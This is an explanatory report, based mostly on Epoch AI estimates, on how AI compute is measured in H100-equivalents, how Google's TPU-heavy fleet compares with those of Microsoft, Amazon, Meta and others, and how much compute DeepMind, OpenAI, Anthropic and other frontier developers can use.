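# Google's share of AI compute, its rivals' growth, and who could train frontier models in 2030

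## What AI compute is and how it is counted

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips in data centres that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Google owns more of it than any other company, with about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025. But Google uses its chips for many things besides building AI models, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owns almost no chips, but it rents them and may have had as much compute to work with as DeepMind did.

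Companies want compute because larger models trained on more data have kept performing better, and both the larger size and the extra data require more arithmetic. So it matters how large Google's lead is, how fast rivals could close it, and which organisations will be able to train frontier models (those at or near the best performance of the day) in 2030.

Companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Most public numbers come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that pieces them together from company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives its figures as medians with 90% intervals, which come from running a model many times with different plausible inputs. Epoch acknowledges that some of those inputs are guesses, and the intervals are wide.

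### Chips, FLOP and FLOP per second

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and inference, which means running the finished model, uses them to answer users. Both consist mostly of multiplying and adding, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. A chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel is therefore much faster at this work than an ordinary processor with a few sophisticated units. *AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI chips as those that gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations by sacrificing them on other calculations.

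The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from chips for computer graphics. Google designs its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon designs one called Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000.

The basic unit of AI compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic a job takes, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip can do it. Writing "FLOPS" for both causes much confusion.

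Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2.3×10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2.1×10^25, almost 10,000 times as much. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Running at that speed without pause, one H100 would need about 336 years to do GPT-4's arithmetic. A hundred thousand of them would do the same amount of work in about 30 hours, because their combined speed is 100,000 times higher.

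*Transformative AI and Compute* cautions that the speeds on a chip's datasheet are peaks. A chip reaches its peak only when the work suits it perfectly, and no real job does. Much of the time, its arithmetic units are idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips.

A chip also has several peak speeds, one for each level of numerical precision, meaning the number of bits (zeros and ones) used to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have found that their models work well with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI describes a move over the years from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little room left to go lower. Two chips have to be compared at the same precision, or part of the difference in speed will come from the number of bits rather than the chips.

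### The H100-equivalent

A count of chips says little about computing capacity, because chips differ so much. Epoch converts them all into one unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second)

The formula uses a chip's "dense" speed, not the higher speed that some vendors quote for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed.

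Amazon's Trainium2 has a peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so each Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 H100e. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of them by early 2026, or roughly 920,000 H100e. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53. A million chips can therefore equal about 660,000 H100e if they are Trainium2s or about 2.5 million if they are GB200s.

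The unit is convenient but crude. It does not account for a chip's memory capacity, its memory bandwidth (how quickly data moves between memory and the arithmetic units), how fast it exchanges data with other chips, or how good its software is. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the count of operations "only half the story." Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

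During inference, a model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's numbers and its record of the conversation so far from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Li (2026) therefore set out a second measure for Epoch in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

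The two measures give very different growth rates. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the test case behind the index, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. On that workload, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight older H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about two and a half times as high. Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, provides half of the world's peak computing speed and about 73% of its capacity to serve agents.

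This matters for Google, whose fleet is mostly TPUs. Switching from H100e to the newer index cuts the combined share of all chips other than Blackwell from half of the total to 27% (the TPUv7 alone still has about 14%). A lead in H100e is therefore decent evidence about who can train large models, but weaker evidence about who can serve the most users. The newer index also has limits. It is calculated from hardware specifications and leaves out software maturity, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput.

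### From watts to chips

Companies that don't disclose how many chips they have often disclose their power capacity instead. OpenAI, for example, reported 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anyone who knows roughly which chips a company uses can convert such figures to H100e.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the server. A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts for each GPU in it, since the other components need power too. Networking and other computing equipment add about 14%, which brings the total to 1,453 watts per H100. A megawatt therefore supports about 688 of them. The same steps for other chips give different yields:

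| Chip | H100e per chip | Watts per chip, with its share of other computing equipment | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (Hopper generation) | 1.00 | 1,453 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | about 871 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,211 |

OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips, and Epoch assumes that its fleet has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. At the end of 2025 that meant roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which works out to about 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's full model, which also allows for some older chips and for errors in the inputs, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

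Computing capacity per megawatt rises because each generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt. A GB200 draws 44% more power than an H100 but is 2.5 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year. OpenAI's whole fleet had an estimated 384,000 H100e on 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, or 640 H100e per megawatt, and an estimated 916 or so per megawatt at the end of 2025. Its power supply roughly tripled during 2025, while its computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold. Growth in gigawatts therefore understates growth in compute, and a data centre planned for 2028 should hold far more H100e per gigawatt than one that opened in 2024.

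Chip design also affects how much compute a company gets from each megawatt, so two companies with equal power capacity can have noticeably different amounts of compute. Epoch estimates that Google's recent TPUs provide about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, slightly more than the Nvidia mix of late 2025 and a third more than Trainium2.

Power figures also differ in what they cover. "IT power" covers only the computing equipment. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, which Epoch allows could make it 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. OpenAI did not specify which it meant. Epoch gives 90% odds to IT power, partly because a facility power figure would imply that OpenAI has just over 1 million H100e, which looks too low. Some figures count only the chips' rated power, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice that.

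### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A few companies with very large data centres, known as hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute. They are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some lists, Oracle. Only some of the organisations that build the leading models are hyperscalers.

Google, which here includes its parent company Alphabet, owns the chips. Its division Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models and does other AI research. DeepMind competes for chips with the rest of the company, including search, advertising, translation and Google Cloud, which rents computers to outside customers. One of these customers is Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Gemini. The boundary between DeepMind and the rest of Google is unclear, and Epoch is unsure how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary products.

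Meta has a similar structure. Its lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares the company's chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, but Meta has no cloud division. Microsoft and Amazon also have labs, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* judges much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. Both companies matter more here because they rent chips to other developers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Anthropic can rent from SpaceX because SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, now called SpaceXAI. Before the purchase, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the chips it used.

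Epoch believes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI had the most compute of all AI developers in 2025 and 2026. Its estimates do not yet cover the leading Chinese labs, which compete with these five on model quality.

Because the owner of a chip is often not its user, there are several correct ways to count Google's compute. The broadest is to count the compute it owns. Epoch attributes rented chips to their owner and generally counts a chip from when its vendor records the sale. By this measure, Google had about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had almost none.

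Compute in operation is smaller than compute delivered, because a delivered chip still needs a server, a building and a power connection. The delay is only weeks or months, but when a fleet multiplies within a year, chips from the latest quarter make up a large part of the total. Epoch's central estimate is that 69% of Google's chips, or about 3.4 million H100e, were running at the end of 2025.

The compute a developer uses is the portion of running chips available to its researchers and products, whoever owns the chips. DeepMind uses an estimated 1.6 million H100e, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.6 million. The comparable figure for OpenAI is 1.74 million. Google's 5.0 million counts purchases rather than working capacity, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's figure.

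A single training run uses even less compute. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known runs of its time, on 16,000 H100s in 2024. By the end of that year, the whole company had the equivalent of 500,000 to 800,000. A run's size is measured in total FLOP rather than in chips. Construction Physics estimates that GPT-4's training run took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, DeepMind's 1.6 million H100e could in principle do that much arithmetic in less than two hours. In practice, a developer trains a model on only some of its chips, for weeks or months and at well below peak speed, and uses the rest to serve users and test ideas for the next model.

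## How much more compute Google owns than other companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns 5 million H100e, based mostly on the accounts of the companies that sell the chips. Microsoft is second with about 3.5 million, so the estimates would have to be quite far off for Google not to be first.

### From revenue to chips to owners

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, excluding networking equipment. It splits that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales mix, and divides each model's share by an estimated price per chip. The H100e formula then converts the resulting chip counts into computing capacity.

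In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its Blackwell chips. Epoch assumes that Nvidia earned between $33,000 and $42,000 per GB200. At $37,000 each, $11 billion corresponds to about 300,000 chips, or 750,000 H100e.

The prices are uncertain because large buyers negotiate them privately, but the results can be checked against Nvidia's own figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low.

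There is less evidence about who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia does not disclose each customer's share, but analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia estimated them for 2024. Epoch averages these estimates, then adjusts them to fit Nvidia's later statements and the customers' capital expenditure (capex, a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips).

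The analysts' estimates gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capex on Nvidia than the year before, even though it was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13%. It gives Microsoft 21%, Google and Amazon about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. Hyperscalers pay 5–10% less per server than smaller cloud companies, so they get about 3–6% more chips per dollar than the average customer. Microsoft's 21% of the revenue therefore buys about 22% of the chips.

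Epoch uses different methods for other owners. For xAI, it adds up the capacity of the company's two large data centres near Memphis. For CoreWeave, it uses the power capacity and chip counts that the company reports to investors. It counts all Trainium chips as Amazon's and, through 2025, all TPUs as Google's.

Estimates like these can be far off. In early January 2026, Epoch estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on satellite data about Amazon's data centres and analysts' guesses about how many of the chips those sites held. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, so Epoch's estimate had been about 1.8 times the actual number. Google has never disclosed a comparable figure for TPUs, which are the largest single item in the ownership data.

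### The TPU estimate

The evidence on TPUs is at least better than the evidence on Trainium was, because Google buys them from another company. Google designs the overall architecture, while the chip company Broadcom does the detailed physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom is listed on the stock market and has to report its revenue. For 2025, Epoch's calculation goes roughly like this:

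1. Broadcom had about $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors. About 65% of it came from custom AI chips and the rest from networking, which leaves $13 billion.
2. Google accounted for about 90% of the custom chips, or roughly $12 billion.
3. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom an estimated $4,600–5,500 to produce, counting the processor itself, memory, packaging and assembly. Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is probably around 60%. The price is the production cost divided by (1 − margin), and the median estimate is $12,000. The same calculation gives about $4,100 for the TPUv6e and $6,000 for the TPUv5p.
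4. Dividing Google's spending by the average price gives the number of chips. The average depends on how many chips of each generation Broadcom produced in each quarter.

Epoch AI says Google took delivery of roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, which implies an average price of about $6,000. That is plausible because most of the chips that year were v6e and v5p, and v7 production only started in the second half. Google's capex offers another check. It rose by about 75% between 2024 and 2025. If Google's spending with Broadcom grew at the same rate from $7–7.5 billion in 2024, it reached $12–13 billion in 2025.

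The mix of TPU generations is the least certain input, since Epoch had to rely heavily on conversations with TPU experts. Confusing v6e chips with v7 chips would not change the estimate much. A v7 costs Google about three times as much but has well over twice the peak speed, so the cost per H100e is fairly similar. Mistakes about the v5p matter more, because it does much less arithmetic per dollar.

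Epoch AI estimates that Google owned almost 4 million H100e in TPUs at the end of 2025, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. It also owned about 1 million H100e in Nvidia chips.

### Google and the next six owners

The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025. Google's 5 million H100e is about a quarter of the world total, so the shares assume a total of 20 million.

| Owner | Compute owned, million H100e | Share of world total | Google's total as a multiple |
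|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5.0 (almost 4.0 in TPUs, interval 3.1–4.5) | 25% | – |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | 1.4 |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12–13% | 2.0 |
| Meta | about 2.25 | 11% | 2.2 |
| Oracle | just over 1.0 | 5% | almost 5 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 (interval 0.81–0.87) | 4% | 5.9 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | 9 |

Google would still lead Microsoft under most plausible errors in the estimates. If the number of TPUs were at the low end of its interval, Google would still have a little over 4 million H100e. Errors in Nvidia's total sales would shift both companies' totals in the same direction, so Epoch AI warns against reading too much into overlapping intervals. These errors would affect Microsoft more, though, since nearly all of its compute comes from Nvidia chips. If Blackwells were undercounted by as much as Huang's disclosure suggests, the correction would add at most a few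 hundred thousand H100e to Microsoft's total. The two companies would have nearly equal compute only if TPUs had also been greatly overcounted.

The multiples for the smaller owners are less reliable than they look. Epoch counts Google's chips when Broadcom records the sale but counts most of xAI's when they start running. If we count only the 3.4 million H100e that Google probably had in operation, Google has about 6 times as much compute as xAI rather than 9 times. CoreWeave had about 781,000 of its 852,000 H100e in operation, so counting only operating chips reduces Google's multiple over CoreWeave from 5.9 to 4.4.

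Epoch AI's data leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because these companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon do. As a rough guide to the scale, Meta paid Broadcom about $1 billion in 2024, roughly a seventh of what Google paid. The data also omit Amazon's Trainium3, which had only just come into use, and any TPUs that Google bought before 2023. Including all these chips would change the totals somewhat, but probably not the ranking of the top companies.

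Chinese companies together own about 1 million H100e, just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which Epoch estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%, still less than Microsoft's share.

### How concentrated ownership is

Epoch AI calculates that the five US hyperscalers in the table owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their share may not keep rising. Nvidia said its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from other customers, and the five companies' share of its data-centre revenue fell to slightly over 50%.

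Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A single owner with everything would score 100² = 10,000, and a hundred owners with 1% each would score 100. Squaring makes large owners count for much more than small ones. For the seven companies in the table, using unrounded shares:

625 + 306 + 156 + 127 + 28 + 18 + 8 ≈ 1,270

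The remaining 21% belongs to many smaller owners. CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of them should have much more than 4%, and together they can add at most about 90 points to the index. That puts the index between about 1,270 and 1,360, the same as if seven or eight equal-sized companies owned all the compute.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The US antitrust agencies generally describe markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated, and AI compute is in the lower half of that range. The index would be close to 1,800 if Google had about a third of the world's compute and everyone else's shares shrank in proportion.

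The comparison with the guidelines is loose because the guidelines are about companies that compete to sell something, while Meta has no cloud division and Google keeps a lot of its compute for itself. So a developer who wants to rent a very large number of chips has fewer suppliers to choose from than the index suggests.

### Why Google has the most

Google started designing AI chips long before most of its rivals. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Google realised in 2013 that it would have to double its number of data centres to use AI on a large scale. So it designed its own chip instead of relying only on chips from other companies, and put the first TPUs into production in 2016. From the second generation, in 2017, Google connected TPUs within and across server racks so that many could work on one job. It began renting them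 to cloud customers in 2018.

Google also had a reason to keep buying and improving TPUs before chatbots existed, because it needed them for the recommendation models behind search and advertising, its main AI workload until 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) calls the TPU programme the most mature of the hyperscalers' efforts to make their own AI chips.

The other reason is that Google pays less for its chips. Nvidia's gross margin on its chips is about 75%, so customers pay about four times what a chip costs to make. At Broadcom's margin of about 60%, Google pays 2.5 times the production cost. Epoch AI estimates that the B200, the Blackwell chip inside the GB200, costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, not much more than a TPUv7 costs Broadcom. Yet buyers pay $33,000–42,000 for a GB200, while Google pays about $12,000 for a TPUv7.

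That comparison overstates the TPU's cost advantage, because the GB200's price includes other server components. A better comparison is the full cost of owning and running the hardware. Patel and colleagues estimate that for Google this cost is about 44% lower per TPUv7 than per GB200. The TPUv7's peak speed is about 10% lower, so its cost per unit of peak compute is about 38% lower. A given budget therefore buys Google about 1.6 times as much peak compute in TPUs as it would in GB200s.

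Capex figures fit with this. Epoch puts Google's capex at about $90 billion in 2025, compared with about $110 billion for Microsoft and still more for Amazon, yet Google owns more AI compute than either. This is only suggestive, because capex also covers land, buildings, ordinary servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and because the compute stock includes chips from earlier years.

Google's customers also get part of the saving. Patel and colleagues think a customer renting TPUv7s from Google can pay up to 30% less than the cost of a GB200, even after Google adds its profit.

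It is less clear how good TPUs are at training. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom’s AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* reports that Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, thinks a TPUv7 is about as fast as Nvidia's GB300 in inference but only about half as fast in training. He says a model that takes 35–50 days to train on Nvidia's latest chips would take about three months on TPUs. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, argue that power limits prevent Nvidia's chips from sustaining their advertised speeds, and that a skilled team can get a larger fraction of the peak speed out of TPUs than out of Blackwells.

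Neither side presents a test in which the same team trained the same model on both chips, and Arcuri calls his training times anecdotal. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, so they are good enough for frontier models, but that doesn't show how many are needed. The TPUv7 and the GB300 have similar ratings in H100e, so if Arcuri is right, the unit overstates the TPUv7's value for training by nearly a factor of two. If the same were true of all Google's TPUs, its fleet would be worth roughly 3 million H100e for training, putting it behind Microsoft's. But most of the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025 were older models, which Arcuri's comparison does not cover.

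Despite the cost advantage, Google still buys a lot of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI says these are still the most popular choice among cloud customers, and cites an industry analyst who says Google cannot get enough TPUs to fill its data centres.

### Estimates of the lead since 2023

In 2023, people in the industry began to divide AI companies into the "GPU-rich" and the "GPU-poor" by how many of Nvidia's scarce GPUs they could get. The terms didn't fit Google well, because much of its compute was in its own chips, called TPUs. SemiAnalysis had already argued that April that Google's systems matched Nvidia's in performance and cost, even though individual TPUs had worse specifications.

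In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 3 million H100s between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2024. Its estimate for Google's TPUs relied partly on a SemiAnalysis report that Google had installed "millions" of them in data centres drawing over 1 gigawatt. This came to about 650,000 H100 equivalents, assuming the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPUv4. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported the finding as Google having TPUs equivalent to at least 600,000 H100s, which together with its Nvidia chips probably gave it more AI compute than any other company.

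The chart site Voronoi lists 2024 totals of 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. Google therefore had 1.9 times as much compute as Microsoft in mid-2024, and 1.4 times as much at the end of 2025. Over the same period, its lead fell from 3.1 to 2.2 times over Meta and from 4.3 to 2.0 times over Amazon. The absolute gap between Google and Microsoft still grew from about 0.6 million to 1.5 million H100e, because both fleets had multiplied.

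Google's lead has probably narrowed, but the two estimates aren't directly comparable. The older one compared chips by their 16-bit speed, used different evidence for TPUs and left out Trainium. Leaving Amazon's 920,000 H100e of Trainium2 out of the 2025 figure too would still put Google's lead over Amazon at about 3.2 times, down from 4.3 in the older estimate.

TPU production sped up in 2026. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are also more powerful, the compute shipped doubled. Over the two quarters, Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100-equivalents, compared with the almost 4 million in TPUs that Google had at the end of 2025. By contrast, the computing power sold each quarter across all AI chips grows about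 2.5 times per year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Even so, production is probably behind what some analysts expected. Arcuri forecast in Mint that Broadcom would ship around 3.7 million TPUs in 2026. The second and third quarters together account for only about 1.3 million, so the first and fourth would have to supply 2.4 million. But Broadcom expects further growth. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代* gives Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter from May to July as $16.7 billion, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* gives the company's forecast for the following quarter as $21.7 billion.

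Google does not receive all of these chips. Broadcom now sells some TPUs directly to Anthropic, which Toyo Keizai says has overtaken Google as Broadcom's largest customer. Anthropic does not necessarily get more chips than Google, though, because it buys complete racks. Patel and colleagues value its first 400,000 TPUs at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip, about twice what Google pays for the chip alone. In April 2026, Epoch expected Anthropic to end up owning 10–20% of the year's TPUs, an estimate that now looks low. Broadcom does not disclose how its TPU shipments split between the two companies, so the 3 million H100e is an upper limit on what these shipments added to Google's own stock.

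## How much compute each frontier developer can use

Google DeepMind has to share Google's chips, while OpenAI can use nearly everything it rents for its own models. So the company that owns the most compute need not have the best-supplied AI developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025:

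| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
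| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts for its two large data centres |

OpenAI's median is 10% higher than DeepMind's, even though Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI rented. But OpenAI's interval lies entirely inside DeepMind's, so either could have had more. DeepMind and Meta's lab have the widest intervals because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips. All the figures describe chips available to a developer, some of which may have been idle at times.

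### From Google's chips to DeepMind's

Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and multiplies by 0.69, the estimated share that was running, to get about 3.42 million. Google has indicated that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, so Epoch AI then estimates DeepMind's share of each half.

DeepMind has a part of the Cloud half because Google Cloud sells access to Gemini. Businesses can subscribe to Gemini or connect their own software to it through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to the model. Epoch counts the chips that do this work as DeepMind's, and it counts Gemini's consumer products the same way. DeepMind's fraction of Google's running chips is therefore:

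Cloud share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use

With the median inputs, this is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46. Multiplying 3.42 million by 0.46 gives about 1.57 million H100e. The published median is slightly higher, at 1.58 million, because it is the median of many simulated products rather than the product of the medians.

The same inputs imply the following division of Google's running chips:

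| Use | Share | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers' own work, and other developers' models on Google Cloud | 32.5% | 1.11 |
| Gemini for business customers | 17.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepMind's research and training, and Gemini for consumers | 28.5% | 0.97 |
| Advertising, recommendations and other internal uses | 21.5% | 0.74 |

If this is about right, Google's outside customers had more of its chips than DeepMind's researchers did.

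Two of the inputs, DeepMind's share of the Cloud half and its share of the internal half, are largely guesses. The next table shows the results when one input at a time is moved to each end of its 90% interval and the others stay at their medians. In the last row, both of DeepMind's shares move together.

| Input | Low and high values | DeepMind's compute, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Google owned | 4.25 and 5.85 million H100e | 1.35 and 1.86 |
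| Share of it running | 55% and 88% | 1.26 and 2.02 |
| Cloud's share of running chips | 45% and 55% | 1.61 and 1.54 |
| DeepMind's part of Cloud | 20% and 61% | 1.32 and 2.02 |
| DeepMind's part of internal use | 40% and 81% | 1.28 and 1.98 |
| Both of DeepMind's parts | both low and both high | 1.03 and 2.43 |

The two guesses affect the result about equally, and together they affect it more than anything else. Epoch assumes they are partly correlated, so they will often be too low or too high at the same time. The Cloud share, the only one of these inputs that Google has commented on, hardly affects the result. DeepMind has a substantial part of both halves, so moving chips from one half to the other doesn't change its total much.

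The share of chips that were running matters as much as either guess about DeepMind. Epoch derives it from an assumed delay of half a quarter to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use, for which there is little direct evidence. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. If Google was equally fast, well over 69% of its chips were running and DeepMind had more compute than the central estimate.

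### Evidence on how Google divides its chips

The figure of one half for 2025 comes from a news report of remarks by Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, from February 2026, she said she expected "just over half" of machine-learning compute to go to Cloud in 2026. At an investor conference in March, she said half or just over half, according to Alphabet's transcript (Alphabet, 2026).

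She didn't say whether she meant dollars, electrical power or computing speed. If she meant dollars, Cloud probably had less than half of the H100e, since Google's own teams mostly use TPUs and Cloud customers also rent Nvidia chips, which cost Google more per H100e. But a somewhat lower Cloud share would raise DeepMind's total only slightly.

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's part of the Cloud half by comparing Gemini with its competitors. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, ranks Anthropic first in sales of AI models to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference at the end of 2025, so Google probably used less than that to serve Gemini to businesses. This gives a rough upper limit of somewhat over half of the Cloud half, but little indication of how far below that DeepMind's part is.

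Gemini's traffic isn't enough to determine how much compute Google uses to serve it. According to Alphabet, customers were processing over 10 billion tokens a minute through its APIs at the end of 2025, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier. But the cost of serving Gemini had fallen by 78% per unit during the year, so the number of chips needed to process a given number of tokens was changing quickly. That number also depends on which models customers use and how long their requests are.

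There is more evidence about the internal half, but it is mixed. One piece is an expense in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which Alphabet says is primarily shared AI research and development, along with some philanthropic, legal and personnel costs. It was $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 was similar, at $19 billion, including about $8 billion on compute.

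Epoch AI thinks Google pays less than $1 per H100e-hour, or less than about $8,700 per H100e a year. That is less than half of what Nvidia chips cost on the cloud, because TPUs are cheaper and DeepMind doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. If Alphabet was spending $15–20 billion a year on the AI part of Alphabet-level activities by December 2025, and DeepMind spent 42% of that on compute, as OpenAI did, then at $8,700 each it could pay for 720,000 to 970,000 H100e for research and training alone.

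Gemini's consumer products also need chips, so the central estimate of 0.97 million for both may be a little low. But cheap compute could mean that DeepMind spends a smaller part of its budget on chips and more on staff. Alphabet doesn't publish that split, so Epoch uses the accounts only as weak supporting evidence.

SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher, with about 40% of all Google's compute going to DeepMind training, which presumably includes research. That would be 1.37 million of the 3.42 million H100e in operation. None of it would come from Cloud's half, so only about 340,000 H100e would remain for consumer Gemini, the AI summaries in Google Search, advertising, YouTube and Google's other internal uses. This is hard to believe, and Epoch AI notes the tension with Ashkenazi's statement. But if SemiAnalysis is right, adding 0.6 million for business use of Gemini brings DeepMind to at least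 1.97 million H100e, more than the median estimate for OpenAI.

The main reason to think DeepMind's share is smaller is the size of Google's other businesses. Google earned about $82 billion from advertising in the last quarter of 2025, compared with $17.7 billion from Cloud. Meta has an advertising business of similar size, and the systems that choose its posts and advertisements use an estimated 0.8 million H100e. If Google's equivalents used as much, they would take almost half of the chips outside Cloud. That would leave about 0.9 million H100e for DeepMind, translation, maps and self-driving cars together, slightly less than the central estimate for DeepMind alone. The comparison is rough because the estimate for Meta is uncertain and Google may run these systems more or less efficiently than Meta does.

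Taken together, this evidence doesn't justify moving far from 46%. The accounts and SemiAnalysis suggest more, and the comparison with Meta suggests less.

### Google's statements since then

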